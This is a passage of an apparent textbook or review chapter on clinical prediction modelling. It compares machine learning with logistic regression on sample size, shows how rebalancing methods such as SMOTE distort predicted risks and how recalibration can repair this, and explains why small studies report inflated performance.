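With real patients, nobody knows the true risks, and a comparison of methods may favour whichever one suits the dataset. A 2014 simulation study addressed both problems by generating new outcomes from known models. It started with real patients, 1,282 with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury. The researchers copied these groups 20, 10 and 6 times respectively, which gave 17,310 to 25,640 records per group.

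They then fitted five methods to each enlarged group: logistic regression, a single decision tree, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates patients with and without the event by the widest margin. They treated each fitted model's risks in turn as the true risks and used them to draw a new outcome at random for every record. They then used all five methods to predict the new outcomes, so each method had the advantage once, when its own fitted model had generated the outcomes.

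The researchers drew development samples from half of the records, starting at 200 patients and growing in steps of 1,000, and used the other half for testing. They repeated every step 100 times and measured how many events per variable each method needed before its optimism in the AUC fell below 0.01.

| Patient group | Event rate | Predictors | EPV needed by logistic regression | EPV needed by a random forest |
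|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer | 46.9% | 7 | 55 to 127 | 850 on its home ground, otherwise not reached |
| Traumatic brain injury | 22.3% | 10 | 18 to 23 | 163 on its home ground, otherwise not reached |
| Minor head injury | 7.6% | 12 | 14 to 28 | not reached |

In the minor head injury group, the range for regression excludes outcomes generated by a tree or a forest, for which no method got below 0.01. The researchers' summary was that regression needs 20 to 50 events per variable. Neural networks, support vector machines and forests often remained too optimistic at more than 200. In the running example, 20 to 50 events per variable would mean 400 to 1,000 events, or 4,000 to 10,000 patients, and 200 would mean 40,000 patients.

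The number of patients without the event partly explains the differences between the groups. When the researchers raised the event rate in the head injury group to 50%, its curves resembled those of the cancer group. For the same number of events, there are far fewer patients without the event at an event rate of 50% than at 7.6%, which makes the sum 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ in the standard error formula almost twice as large. A single EPV threshold therefore cannot suit every event rate.

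Optimism also makes forests look worse than they are. On new patients, the forests did about as well as logistic regression, and in the cancer group they did best even when a neural network had generated the outcomes. Their optimism was large because fully grown trees reproduce the development data almost perfectly, which pushes the apparent AUC towards 1. The forest in Nikolaou's experiment with flipped labels behaved in the same way. A forest's apparent performance is therefore badly misleading, but that alone is no reason to expect poor predictions. The single trees, by contrast, needed only 11 to 17 events per variable to become stable in the head injury group, but still predicted poorly.

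In the simulation, the researchers mostly used the software's default settings, and better tuning might have reduced the flexible methods' need for data. They also noted that the three groups of patients contained little non-linearity, so flexibility could do little to improve predictions. However, copying the patients may have favoured the flexible methods. Most people in the test half had copies in the larger development samples, with the same predictors and true risk, which can help a method that memorises patients.

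### Learning curves on 16 clinical tables

The 2014 simulation did not include boosted trees. Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, included them in a comparison on 16 public datasets of 70,000 to 1,000,000 records each. Eight were artificial, generated from smaller sets of real patients. At each sample size, they averaged the cross-validated AUC across ten samples. They fitted a power law to these averages, or a logarithmic curve where the power law fitted badly, and used the curve to find the sample size at which the AUC came within 0.02 of its value on the full dataset.

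| Method | Median patients needed | Range over the 16 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 696 | 204 to 6,798 |
| Random forest | 3,404 | 250 to 140,499 |
| Boosted trees | 9,960 | 960 to 65,556 |
| Neural network | 12,298 | 1,824 to 180,835 |

These numbers measure how soon each method approaches its own plateau, and the plateaus differ, so the table does not give the size at which one method overtakes another. On the full datasets, boosted trees were best or tied for best in 14 of 16 cases, and logistic regression's AUC was 0.028 lower than theirs on average. On all the data in a diabetes dataset, boosted trees reached 0.829 and regression 0.822. Boosted trees needed 9,306 patients to reach 0.809, while regression reached 0.802 with 1,140 and was probably still ahead at 9,306. In a cholesterol dataset, the final AUCs were 0.736 for boosted trees and 0.669 for regression, a gap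 wide enough for boosted trees to overtake regression long before their curve flattened.

Every method needed less data when the outcome groups were closer in size. Each extra percentage point in the smaller group's share was associated with a 4% to 7% smaller required sample. Weak predictors and complicated relationships generally increased the amount of data needed. Silvey and Liu measured complexity by how much boosted trees outperformed regression on the full dataset, so the datasets where flexible methods had the most to gain were generally also those where they needed the most data.

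The methods again ran on default settings. The network had one layer of 20 units and passed over the data ten times, whatever the sample size. A small sample therefore gave it few training steps, so its poor performance on small samples may be partly due to too little training rather than overfitting. The very low figures for regression and forests, 204 and 250 patients, are probably extrapolated from the fitted curves, because samples usually started at 500. Both figures come from a heart disease dataset that was unusually easy for a medical problem, with regression reaching an AUC of 0.949.

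### Raw signals and summary measurements

All these datasets were tables, in which each column already means something to a doctor. Flexible models have more to gain from raw signals. Baj, Gandin and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of discrimination and calibration performance of ECG-based machine learning models*, used 207,521 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from 92,465 people in Trieste, Italy, to predict who would develop atrial fibrillation within five years. This irregular heart rhythm, which raises the risk of stroke, developed within that period after 12.5% of the recordings.

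The researchers trained a convolutional network on the raw ECG signal, and trained boosted trees and penalised logistic regression on only the measurements that the ECG machine calculates automatically. They trained each model on 1,000 to 150,000 recordings and kept all of a person's recordings on the same side of each split. In the smaller samples, the network's AUC was below 0.70. Boosted trees and regression were almost equal below 10,000 recordings. The network overtook both at around 10,000, with an AUC of 0.75, and reached 0.80 at 150,000. By then boosted trees had levelled off at 0.74 and regression at 0.68.

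The inputs explain much of this pattern. A ten-second ECG from 12 leads, sampled 500 times a second, contains 60,000 numbers. The ECG machine reduces them to about a dozen measurements, including the heart rate, the times at which the main waves start and end, and the direction of the heart's electrical activity. These measurements help a lot when there are few recordings, because cardiologists have already worked out which parts of the signal matter and the model only has to weigh them. The network has to learn its own filters from the data, which takes thousands of examples.

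But the dozen measurements leave out most of the signal, such as small irregularities in the shape of a wave. Boosted trees can combine the measurements in complicated ways but can't recover the missing signal, so their curve flattens while the network's keeps rising. The final gap of 0.06 therefore reflects a difference in inputs as well as in models, and Baj and colleagues expect that better hand-made measurements would improve the boosted trees. They also left out age and sex to isolate the contribution of the ECG. People who developed atrial fibrillation were older, with a median age of 74 against 65 for those who didn't, and a regression model that included age might have come closer to the network.

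A small hospital should not take 10,000 recordings as a general threshold. At this event rate, 10,000 recordings include about 1,250 that preceded atrial fibrillation, roughly 40 times the number of events in the running example. The researchers also used more than 50,000 further recordings to choose the models' settings, and they took the network's design from earlier work on the same disease. A team with only 10,000 recordings would have to choose the settings and design using those same recordings, so its network would probably need more than 10,000 to catch up.

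### Networks trained on a few dozen scans

Some researchers train networks on far smaller sets of images. Huang, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Dataset Size on 3D CNN Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Classification*, trained a three-dimensional convolutional network with 2.8 million weights to detect bleeding in or around the brain on CT scans. They studied three types of bleed separately, using 20 to 50 scans with a bleed and 20 to 150 without. Radiologists usually recognise such bleeds easily, so the scans contain a strong signal. Even so, the AUC exceeded 0.7 for all three types only with the largest combination, 50 scans with a bleed and 150 without.

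The smallest sets sometimes gave higher AUCs than larger ones, most clearly for bleeding into the space around the brain. Huang and colleagues regard these values as falsely high, and the small size of the tests supports this view. With 20 scans of each kind and five-fold cross-validation, each test uses four scans with a bleed and four without, so its AUC is calculated from only 16 pairs. On such a test, a model that guesses at random will score an average AUC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.22. Averaging five tests only reduces the standard deviation to about 0.1. The researchers also adjusted the network's settings by hand to get the best accuracy and AUC, which favours settings that scored well by chance.

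Accuracy, the share of scans classified correctly, was also misleading. It was highest with only 20 bleeds. The ratio of bleeds to normal scans is enough to produce this effect, because with 20 bleeds and 150 normal scans, a program that never reports a bleed is right 88% of the time. Huang and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to the small sample.

Small networks can learn from a few hundred images if the task is simple enough. D’souza, Huang and Yeh (2020), in *Structural Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained thousands of network designs from scratch on small sets of handwritten digits. The best design reached 91% accuracy with 500 images and 94% with 1,000. Choosing the best design over a random one improved accuracy by 28% with 100 images but only 13% with 1,000, so the choice mattered more when there were fewer images. The best design depended more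 on the kind of image than on the number of images.

Neither finding helps much with 30 events. Almost every handwritten digit has one correct label that anyone can read off the image, while the outcome of a treatment depends largely on factors missing from the predictors. Choosing a design also requires data. With 100 images, D'souza and colleagues ranked 7,103 designs by their errors on 40 validation images, far too few to separate so many candidates reliably.

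The advice to use a smaller network when patients are few also has weaker support than it may seem. In *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, Rahman (2026) took networks already trained on ordinary photographs and compared them on functional MRI scans from 40 people, 20 of whom had signs that often precede Parkinson's disease. When slices of the same person's scan appeared in both the training and the test data, every network scored about 99%. When nobody in the test data was also in the training data, accuracy fell to between 58% and 67%. MobileNet, the lightest network, was then the most accurate, and VGG19, which has far more weights, was the least accurate.

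The test set contained only four people. When Rahman repeated the random split, MobileNet's accuracy varied from the high 50s to just over 80%, a range more than twice as wide as the gap between the best and worst networks. The theory of variance gives some reason to expect a smaller network to do better with 40 people, but this experiment is too small to confirm it.

### Machine learning against logistic regression in published studies

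Learning curves come mostly from researchers with large datasets. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed ordinary studies in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*. They found 71 papers from 2016 and 2017 that had developed both a logistic regression and a machine learning model for the same clinical outcome. They counted penalised regression as regression and excluded models for images, signals and other data with very many variables. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 predictors and 8 events per predictor.

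From these papers they took 282 comparisons of AUC between machine learning and regression models, and checked each for five flaws: unsound or unclear validation, and differences in how the two models selected variables, handled continuous predictors, corrected for rare outcomes, or in which predictors they were given. In the 145 comparisons with none of these flaws, there was no average difference in AUC. In the other 137, the AUC of machine learning was higher by an average of 0.34 on the logit scale. If a regression model had an AUC of 0.75, that difference would give machine learning an AUC of 0.81.

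The average difference of zero has a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18, so against a regression AUC of 0.75, the average machine learning model could plausibly have had an AUC anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78. One method could still be clearly better on some problems. Christodoulou and colleagues did not examine how the difference varied with sample size or tuning, and they called for studies that vary such factors on the same datasets.

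Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, criticise the review for that omission and for relying on the AUC alone. The reliance was hard to avoid, since 79% of the studies did not report calibration, but it leaves open which kind of model estimates risk more accurately. Despite these criticisms, they argue that clinical tables often favour regression, because they tend to have modest sample sizes, a lot of noise and a few well-chosen predictors with nearly linear effects.

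*COVID-19 Prognostic Models*, a debate article from 2021, draws a conclusion more favourable to machine learning. It treats the higher AUCs in the comparisons at high risk of bias as a potential advantage of machine learning. This misreads the label, which refers to flaws in how a study compared the models. Flaws such as tuning on the test patients raise the AUC of a flexible model without making it any better. The article's claim that machine learning has done better in large datasets with many variables is stronger. Christodoulou and colleagues had little evidence on this, since all 23 of their comparisons with more than 100 predictors were at high risk of bias. Even so, the median difference in AUC in those comparisons was close to zero.

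The learning curves suggest how both sides can be right. At 1,250 patients, regression has usually almost stopped improving with more data, while boosted trees and neural networks are typically still improving. Machine learning could therefore match regression at that size and clearly outperform it at 100,000, provided that the data contain patterns that regression misses. The regression models in the review could also have been improved. Only seven of the 71 studies checked whether any predictor had a non-linear effect, and allowing for such effects requires far fewer coefficients than a neural network does.

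The methods have changed since 2017, when 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used a single hidden layer, but small studies still produce a similar pattern. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a 2025 review of models for stroke patients, found a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning. The AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 for regression and from 0.65 to 0.98 for machine learning, a spread the review attributes partly to small samples and overfitting. *Prediction models for progression and outcomes in degenerative cervical myelopathy*, a 2026 review of models for compression of the spinal cord in the neck, describes a regression model with three predictors that had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77 and had passed external validation. One machine learning model reached 0.93, but none of the machine learning studies had tested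 a model on patients from elsewhere, and one of them considered 1,032 image measurements with about 0.08 events for each.

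## Rare outcomes and what rebalancing the data does

The hospital in the running example has two separate problems: it has only 30 events, and it has nine patients without the complication for every patient who had it. Researchers often treat them as one problem, called class imbalance, and try to solve it by changing the ratio. A registry with 30,000 events among 300,000 patients has the same ratio but plenty of information about every predictor. A study with 30 events among 60 patients has an equal ratio but less information than the running example, with a standard error of 0.26σ instead of 0.19σ for a difference between the groups. Only more patients who had the event can make up for a shortage of events. An unequal ratio does little harm by itself, but it makes one common measure of performance almost useless.

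### High accuracy without finding anyone

That measure is accuracy, which was also misleading in the study of brain bleeds. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out that at an event rate of 1%, a model that calls everyone low-risk is right 99% of the time but finds none of the patients who have the event. In the running example, the same model would be 90% accurate. Real models can be less accurate than one that makes the same prediction for everyone. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on rebalancing, describes a decision tree for mammography data that was about 97% accurate, when always predicting the larger group would have been 97.68% accurate.

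A model classifies patients by flagging those whose risk is above a threshold as high-risk, and software commonly sets this threshold at 50%. Suppose a model gives the three groups of patients from the earlier example their correct risks of 2%, 7% and 21%. No patient reaches 50%, so the model's sensitivity (the share of patients with the event whom it flags) is 0%, and its specificity (the share of patients without the event whom it doesn't flag) is 100%. Every risk is correct and only the threshold is wrong, though these results can make it look as if the model has ignored the rare group. A 50% threshold implies that missing an event is exactly as bad as treating one patient unnecessarily, which few doctors would accept for a serious complication. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

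### Four ways to rebalance 300 patients

Many researchers keep the 50% threshold and change the data instead, usually until the two groups are the same size.

Random undersampling discards patients from the larger group. In the running example, it keeps all 30 patients with the event and only 30 of the other 270. This discards 80% of the data and raises the standard error from 0.19σ to 0.26σ.

Random oversampling copies patients from the smaller group. Adding 240 copies drawn from the 30 events gives 540 records, 270 in each group. This discards no data, but the copies add no new information. Software that treats every record as a different patient calculates a standard error of 0.09σ, less than half the true value. If all 20 predictors were pure noise, about eight would then pass a significance test at the 5% level, instead of the expected one. An analyst who selects predictors after oversampling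 will therefore keep far too many.

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, dates from 2002 and invents new patients. It takes a real patient with the event, xᵢ, and picks at random one of the five most similar patients who also had the event, xⱼ. It then places the new patient at a random point on the line between them:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

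If one patient is 60 with a sodium level of 130 and the other is 70 with a level of 138, a λ of 0.25 gives a patient aged 62.5 with a level of 132. To balance the running example, SMOTE has to generate 240 synthetic patients from 30 real ones. If those 30 happen to be unusually old for patients with this complication, the synthetic patients will be too.

The patients SMOTE invents will also be too much alike. Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, show that with very many predictors, invented patients have only two thirds of the variance of real ones. This is because even a patient's nearest neighbours differ from that patient nearly as much as a randomly chosen patient would. If a predictor has variance σ², a point a fraction λ of the way between two such patients has variance σ²[(1 − λ)² + λ²], and the bracket averages 2/3 over λ from 0 to 1. Categories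 cause a different problem, because a point between a man and a woman has a value for sex that no real patient has. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, warn that SMOTE can also produce unrealistic combinations of laboratory values.

Class weights make each event count more during fitting, nine times as much in the running example, without changing the data. In logistic regression, this gives exactly the same coefficients as entering each event nine times.

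### How rebalancing inflates the risks

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the error that a changed ratio causes. For a patient with predictor values x,

odds of the event = (frequency of x among patients with the event / frequency of x among patients without it) × (number with the event / number without it).

Undersampling removes patients at random, so apart from chance it leaves the first factor unchanged. It changes the second from 30/270 to 30/30, which makes everyone's predicted odds nine times what they should be. On the logit scale, this adds ln 9, or about 2.2. A true risk of 10% has odds of 1/9, which become 1, so the predicted risk is 50%. A true risk of 20% has odds of 1/4, which become 9/4, so the predicted risk is 69%.

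| | True risk | Risk reported after training at 50% events |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk group (100 patients) | 2% | 16% |
| Middle group (100 patients) | 7% | 40% |
| High-risk group (100 patients) | 21% | 71% |
| Expected events in all 300 | 30 | 126 |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.73 |

As with model B in the earlier example, the AUC and calibration slope stay the same and only the calibration intercept changes, here to −2.2. In general, equalising the groups adds ln((1 − π)/π) to the logit, where π is the event rate, so the error is larger for rarer events. At an event rate of 1%, the logit rises by ln 99, or 4.6, and a true risk of 1% becomes a predicted risk of 50%.

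van den Goorbergh and colleagues checked this for logistic regression, with and without a ridge penalty. They simulated 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 patients, 3 to 24 predictors, and event rates of 30%, 10% and 1%. The formula predicts intercepts of −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6 at those rates. After undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, the median intercepts were −0.7 or lower, −2.1 or lower, and −4.5 or lower. Without rebalancing, they were between −0.05 and 0.03.

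### Moving the threshold instead

Rebalancing multiplies everyone's odds by nine, so a patient with a true risk of 10% has a predicted risk of 50% in the rebalanced model. In the running example, a 50% threshold after rebalancing and a 10% threshold on the original model both flag only the high-risk group. Either way, the hospital finds 21 of the 30 events (70% sensitivity) and leaves 191 of the other 270 patients unflagged (71% specificity). Accuracy falls from 90% to 71%, although the model has become more useful.

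The same thing happened with real patients in van den Goorbergh and colleagues' study of 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, which was malignant in 20% of them. At a threshold of 50%, logistic regression on the original data had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%. Sensitivity rose to between 69% and 75% and specificity fell to between 74% and 78% whether the researchers rebalanced the training data or lowered the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in those data before rebalancing. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 for every method.

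The two approaches differ when doctors use the risks themselves. Net benefit measures the value of treating everyone above a threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients.

If the hospital treats patients whose risk is at least 10%, each unnecessary treatment counts as one ninth of a necessary one. The original model flags the high-risk group, and its net benefit is (21 − 79/9)/300, or about 0.04. The rebalanced model gives even the low-risk group a risk of 16%, so the hospital treats all 300 patients. Its net benefit is (30 − 270/9)/300 = 0, the same as treating nobody. For the ovarian tumours, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, so using them to choose patients for treatment would have been worse than treating nobody.

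### Tests with other methods and other patients

Logistic regression follows the formula closely because rebalancing changes little in the model except the constant term. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested whether more flexible methods behave the same way. They simulated 18 scenarios, 2,000 times each, with 8 or 16 predictors and event rates of 50%, 20% and 2%. The smallest training sets had 124 patients, about 25 of them with the event. They applied six methods to the original data and to data rebalanced by undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE, or SMOTE followed by removing records whose outcomes differed from their neighbours'.

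At an event rate of 20%, logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees were all well calibrated without resampling. With resampling, almost all of them overestimated risk. RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble undersample by design, and even without added resampling their intercepts were −1.27 and −1.30, close to the −1.39 given by the formula.

The results at 2% show that having too few events is a different problem from having unequal numbers of events and non-events. With eight predictors and about 36 events, models trained on the original data had calibration intercepts centred on zero, but their calibration varied widely between simulated datasets because there were too few events. Resampling did not fix this instability, and it made the models consistently overestimate risk.

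Resampling did improve some of the rankings. At 2%, every kind raised the AUC of support vector machines and random forests but lowered that of boosted trees. Unlike most rebalanced models, random forests with oversampling often remained well calibrated, probably because a deep tree can put a patient's copies in a small group of their own, where they hardly affect the estimated risks of other patients. Carriero and colleagues also trained the models on real data from 976 intensive care patients, 166 of whom died within 90 days, and tested them on 33,122 others. There, every rebalanced model overestimated risk, even the random forest with oversampling, and a random forest trained on the original data had the highest AUC.

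Andersen and colleagues extended the comparison to ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the ratio of patients with the outcome to those without it in the training data. The methods included logistic regression, several tree-based methods and a neural network. The median change in AUC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), rose by 0.029 to 0.080, so the predicted risks became less accurate.

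Undersampling clearly raised the AUC in one dataset, on low blood sugar in intensive care, from 0.88 to 0.91, but it worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. In another dataset, on cardiovascular death, SMOTE seemed to improve the Brier score of a logistic regression from 0.201 to 0.176, while its AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.62. However, the model trained on the original data had an intercept of −3.30, about what rebalancing would cause at that event rate, so it may already have included class weights.

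Andersen and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to very small datasets with rare events. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) comes close to the running example. It included 572 patients in Vietnam, 53 deaths and 31 candidate predictors, or 1.7 events per variable. The researchers trained six models with SMOTE and added class weights where the method allowed it. On 143 test patients, the calibration intercepts ranged from −1.00 to −1.91. Giving every patient the average risk would have produced a better Brier score than any of the six models. An existing heart failure score did better than this baseline, with a calibration intercept of −0.10.

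Reducing or omitting the rebalancing improved the intercepts and Brier scores and left the AUCs essentially unchanged. With only 13 deaths in the test set, the AUCs were too imprecise to rank the models. Besides the overestimated risks, there were low calibration slopes, 0.50 for logistic regression and 0.21 for one of the boosted-tree models. Overfitting at 1.7 events per variable would produce slopes this low, and restoring the original class ratio does not add events.

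Other studies agree on the direction of the effect but not always on its size. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* searched medical research and found 14 studies that had compared calibration with and without oversampling. Calibration was worse after oversampling in nine and no worse in four, and the results were mixed in one. Most researchers who resample do not check calibration. Intharah and colleagues read 110 applied papers in full, and two of those papers assessed it. Dhiman and colleagues reviewed cancer models and found four studies that had used oversampling or undersampling, none of which checked calibration or recalibrated afterwards.

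### How far recalibration repairs the damage

If researchers have undersampled and know the original event rate, they can undo the error without any more data. They divide the odds by the same factor that rebalancing introduced. For a reported risk p, a true event rate π and training data with equal groups, the corrected risk is

p × π / (p × π + (1 − p) × (1 − π)).

With π = 0.1, the correction turns a reported risk of 50% back into 10%. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* tested a correction of this kind in simulations and on data from the International Stroke Trial. Models trained on resampled data were very poorly calibrated, and the corrected versions generally did better.

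The correction does not work for SMOTE in tree-based models. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested it on five public datasets, one of them medical. Liu measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted and observed shares of events across ten bands of predicted risk. For boosted trees trained with SMOTE, this error was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after. Liu argues that SMOTE changes the characteristics of patients with the event as well as their number, so the first factor in Bayes' theorem changes too.

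The intercepts that Andersen and colleagues report support this explanation. The table compares them with the formula's prediction for four of the ten datasets.

| Outcome and model | Event rate | Predicted by formula | No resampling | Under-sampling | Over-sampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
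| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Undersampling shifts the intercept by about the predicted amount in all four models. SMOTE does the same in logistic regression but shifts it much less in boosted trees, probably because trees can separate many of the synthetic patients from the real ones. Applying the full correction to the boosted-tree model trained with SMOTE would move its intercept from −0.36 to about +2.7 and make its predicted odds roughly 14 times too low.

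Methods that learn the correction from data do not depend on the formula. Platt scaling fits a small logistic regression to the model's risks, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Both need data from patients who were not used to train the model. In Liu's test, isotonic regression reduced the calibration error of the boosted trees from 0.090 to 0.026. Their AUC also fell from 0.863 to 0.835, partly because Liu had to withhold 30% of the training data.

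Models trained with SMOTE and then recalibrated with Platt scaling had an average AUC of 0.848 across all five datasets and both tree-based methods, compared with 0.850 for models trained on the original data. The recalibrated models were better calibrated, but Liu did not apply Platt scaling to the models trained on the original data, so SMOTE may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

Recalibration also has limits that more data would not remove. Carriero and colleagues re-estimated only the intercept, which corrected the average risk but left the slopes unchanged. Even then, resampled models were better calibrated than models trained without resampling in very few cases, all of them support vector machines or random forests. For a small hospital, having few patients is the greater limit. Setting aside 30% of the patients in the running example would leave nine events for recalibration.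 With so few events, even a correction consisting of a single number could leave the odds wrong by a factor of about two in either direction.

Liu's results were much worse for undersampling than for SMOTE. In a dataset with 70 records without the event for each record with it, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this to the size of the training set, about 50 records, because another training set of that size gave the same error. But that set also had equal numbers of records with and without the event, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the ratio. The altered ratio alone would be expected to make a model predict a risk of around 40% for people whose average risk is 1.4%.

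Liu recommends class weights over resampling because class weights raised the average calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.058. That advice applies to the tree-based methods in the study. In logistic regression, class weights shift the predicted risks as much as oversampling does.

### Where resampling helps

A nearest-neighbour classifier handles unequal groups poorly. It finds the training patients most similar to a new one, often five of them, and predicts the outcome most of them had. If a patient's true risk is 21%, the chance that at least three of five similar patients had the event is about 7%, so the classifier flags almost nobody. Lowering the threshold is a crude remedy because five votes allow only six possible scores. Blagus and Lusa found that SMOTE made these classifiers much better at recognising the rare group when there were few predictors. In simulations with 40 to 200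 patients, five predictors and one group making up 10% of the patients, SMOTE also helped penalised logistic regression to classify that smaller group correctly, though moving the threshold might have done the same.

With 1,000 predictors, SMOTE made nearest-neighbour classifiers put most new patients in the rare group, whatever the true ratio. The synthetic patients it creates vary less than real ones, so they lie closer to the centre of the data and become the nearest neighbours of almost everyone. First selecting a small number of predictors prevented this. SMOTE had almost no effect on most of the other methods with so many predictors.

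There is also evidence that SMOTE helps some simple methods rank patients better. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark by Kovács on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of support vector machines from 0.857 to 0.900 and that of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. The benchmark did not include strong tree ensembles, class weights or adjusted thresholds. In later studies that included strong methods, rebalancing generally did not improve them.

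Undersampling can also make training far faster on very large datasets. With 3,000 events and a million patients without the event, keeping only 30,000 of the million would raise the standard error by about 5%, and the formula could then correct the predicted risks. A hospital with only 270 patients without the event needs all of them.

Distorted risks matter less if a task needs only a yes-or-no label, and many studies report that rebalancing improves results. Much of that improvement comes from the choice of measure. A popular one is the G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity. In the running example, lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises the original model's G-mean from 0 to 0.70 without any change to the model. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling in 636 combinations of dataset and method. SMOTE had the better G-mean in 83.5% of them but the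 better AUC in only 49.7%. The precision-recall curve shows what proportion of flagged cases are real events at each level of sensitivity, and SMOTE had the larger area under that curve in only 34.3% of the combinations. Its Brier score was worse in 470 of the 636.

With random forests and boosted trees, choosing the threshold on the training data gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did. SMOTE also lowered AUC by a median of 0.017 for a tabular foundation model, which is a network pretrained on many tables that makes predictions for a new one without refitting.

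Researchers have published many variants of SMOTE that are meant to improve on it. In the papers that introduced them, the new variant beat the original in 79.0% of the 1,395 comparisons that had a winner. These papers are weak evidence, because Intharah and colleagues found that in 35 of the 71 studies they examined, the researchers had used test results to choose settings. Others may have resampled before they split off the test patients, which also inflates measured performance. When Intharah and colleagues ran nine of the simpler variants under the same conditions with random forests and boosted trees, none had a median AUC advantage over SMOTE of more than 0.002.

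## Why small studies report inflated performance

In psychiatry, large studies have tended to report worse performance than small ones, even though models improve as they get more patients. *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* (Schnack and Kahn, 2016) compared studies that used brain scans to tell people with schizophrenia from healthy people. Some small studies reached an accuracy of 90% or more. Above 50 people per group, the highest accuracy fell steadily as studies got larger, to below 70% in those with more than 150 per group. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in 55 autism studies with a median of 80 people. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size was −0.70.

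### Noise in small test sets

Even a fair test is imprecise when it includes few patients. A standard approximation for the standard error (SE) of an AUC is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where A is the true AUC, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of test patients with and without the event, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With 100 test patients, ten events and a true AUC of 0.75, the standard error is 0.09. About 95% of such tests would give an AUC between 0.57 and 0.93. The number of events again matters most: testing on 900 patients without the event instead of 90 would leave the standard error at 0.09, but having 100 events as well would reduce it to 0.03.

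Schnack and Kahn give a simpler formula for the standard error of accuracy, √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/N), where N is the number of people in the test set. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will usually score between 69% and 91% on 50 people, and between 74% and 86% on 200. Recent reviews still include very small studies. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (Walle and Bargshady, 2026) included one with 22 participants, for which the formula gives a standard error of nearly nine percentage points.

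Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) measured this noise in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, using real brain scans from 1,868 people, half of whom had major depression. A linear support vector machine was 61% accurate on the full dataset. They then imitated small studies by drawing 1,000 random samples at each size from 4 to 150 people. In each sample they used leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on everyone but one person, predicts that person's group, and repeats this for each person. They also varied the training and test sets separately to find the source of the errors.

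| What varied in size | Accuracy with 20 people (standard deviation) | Accuracy with 100 people (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole study | 10% to 95% (15 points) | 35% to 81% (6 points) |
| Only the training set, with 300 people in the test | 32% to 69% (7 points) | 51% to 70% (3 points) |
| Only the test set, with one model trained on 1,254 people | 35% to 95% (10 points) | 51% to 79% (4 points) |

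Small test sets made one mediocre model look anything from useless to excellent, while small training sets produced some bad models but none that appeared to exceed 70% accuracy. The same pattern appeared with 48 other combinations of methods, and even with a dummy classifier that ignored the scans.

Flint and colleagues also found that average accuracy stopped improving at about 30 training scans, but this is unlikely to hold for other problems. Their linear model quickly reached a low plateau, and in a competition on the same kind of data, 49 teams using many different methods reached only 60% to 65% accuracy. A small training set reduces accuracy more when there is more to learn from the data.

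Test noise inflates the average reported result when researchers or journals favour the higher results. Without that selection, noise would not raise the average, because it is as likely to lower a result as to raise it.

### Picking the best result

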